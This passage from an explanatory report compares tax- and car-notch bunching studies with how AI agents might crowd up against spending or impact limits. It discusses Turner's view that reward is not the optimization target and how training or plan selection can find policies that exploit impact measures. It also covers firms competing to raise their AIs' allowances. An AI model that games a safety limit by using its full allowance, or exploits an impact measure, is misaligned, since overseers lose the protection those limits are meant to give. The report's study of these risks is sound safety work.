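The tax studies suggest how to test for crowding. Researchers could give an agent the same task repeatedly with a spending limit of $50, $100, $150 or none. If the agent spends about $40 every time, the limit isn't affecting it. If its spending rises with the limit to $49, $98 and $147, the agent is using what it is allowed. The runs without a limit provide a comparison, as light trucks did for Sallee and Slemrod, because an agent that spends $98 under a $100 limit may have needed $98 anyway. Researchers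 would also have to measure the harm separately, since Pakistan's companies show that reported amounts can crowd at a line when the actual amounts don't.

### Reward and what a trained agent pursues

The strong optimizer in this report searches for the plan that maximizes its score. Turner, whose AUP formula puts the impact penalty inside the reward, later came to think that this is the wrong way to describe how reinforcement learning works. He argued this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) and has since added a warning to some of his older posts on impact.

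In training, an agent acts and receives a reward, and the training program then adjusts the agent's neural network to make similar actions more or less likely. According to Turner, the reward works much like a setting for the size and direction of that adjustment. It shapes the network's habits and aims, but getting reward need not be one of those aims, just as people don't necessarily want whatever evolution selected their ancestors for.

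An agent trained under a cost budget of 25 may learn a way of walking that incurs a cost of about 25, without having any representation of the budget. If its designers later lower the budget to 10 for safety but don't retrain it, its cost will stay at about 25. An agent might also stay far below a generous limit because it never tried the plans that would bring it closer. In both cases, how closely the agent approaches the limit depends on its training history, which isn't part of its reward formula.

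The caveat also removes some reassurance, because the ceiling on impact under a graded penalty holds only for an agent that maximizes the penalized score. An agent trained on that score could still choose a plan above the ceiling in a situation unlike its training. The buffer theorem also assumes a maximizer, so neither proof covers real agents if they aren't exact maximizers.

However, a training program that adjusts an agent millions of times is still optimizing, and it can find policies that exploit an impact measure whether or not the finished agent has any goal involving that measure. The adjustable λ moves an agent to its budget in this way. The full pressure toward the limit also returns if designers build a system that writes a thousand plans, discards those above the limit and carries out the highest-scoring one that remains. The selection step favours plans that use the allowance,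 whatever the goals of the component that writes them.

On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Turner called maximizing an objective an unnatural frame for getting the behaviour people want from a very capable AI. He added that people aren't well described as maximizers either, except in the trivial sense that any history maximizes some objective.

### What the human cases can tell us about AI

The tax and car studies support the basic claim that optimizers tend to stop just short of a costly threshold when they would otherwise gain by going further. The crowd near the threshold moves when the threshold moves and disappears when it is removed. The studies also show that crowding requires optimizers to know where the threshold is, control the measured quantity finely and gain enough to make the effort worthwhile. Some groups did not meet these conditions. Wage earners lacked control, some people in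 Pakistan misread the tax tables, and makers of luxury cars had little to gain.

An AI agent could often read the whole schedule, compare thousands of options with little effort and notice a gain of a millionth. This suggests that the share of people who ignore a notch, which was half or more in Pakistan, is a poor guide to how many strong optimizers would ignore a hard limit. The Pakistani taxpayers also became more exact with experience, which also suggests that better optimizers would respond more strongly to a limit. But crowding is more likely below the public, exact lines of a tax code than below a catastrophe threshold whose position nobody knows.

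The number of people who gather just below a notch is an even worse guide to how agents will behave. A notch holds back only people who want to go past it, and most don't, because earning more takes effort and time away from their families. Waseem's model of taxpayers accounts for this effort. An agent with an open-ended goal under a hard limit has no such reason to stop, so it resembles a taxpayer who always wants to earn more. An agent with a task it can finish is more like the person with an income of 300,000, whom the notch doesn't affect.

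People and firms also differ from one another, so they respond to limits differently. About four in five of the cars expected just on the wrong side of a notch stayed there. Ten thousand copies of one AI agent don't differ in this way, so if one finds that the best plan is at the limit, the others facing the same task will probably find it too.

None of the studies measures harm that ends in catastrophe. A carmaker that misjudges a notch pays another $900 per car and can adjust next year's model. Taxpayers and carmakers could therefore learn how close to go by going too far, which is how taxpayers in Pakistan came to cluster more tightly each year. An agent can't learn where a catastrophe threshold is by crossing it.

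Firms will also set the limits on their own AIs. In the same interview, Turner expected that if several companies had powerful AIs with an adjustable impact allowance, competition would tempt each company to set its own a little higher than the others. Each would decide alone, so the most optimistic company would set the highest allowance. A carmaker can't change the Gas Guzzler Tax to suit its engines, but a company that chooses its own AI's impact limit can raise it whenever the agent gets close.
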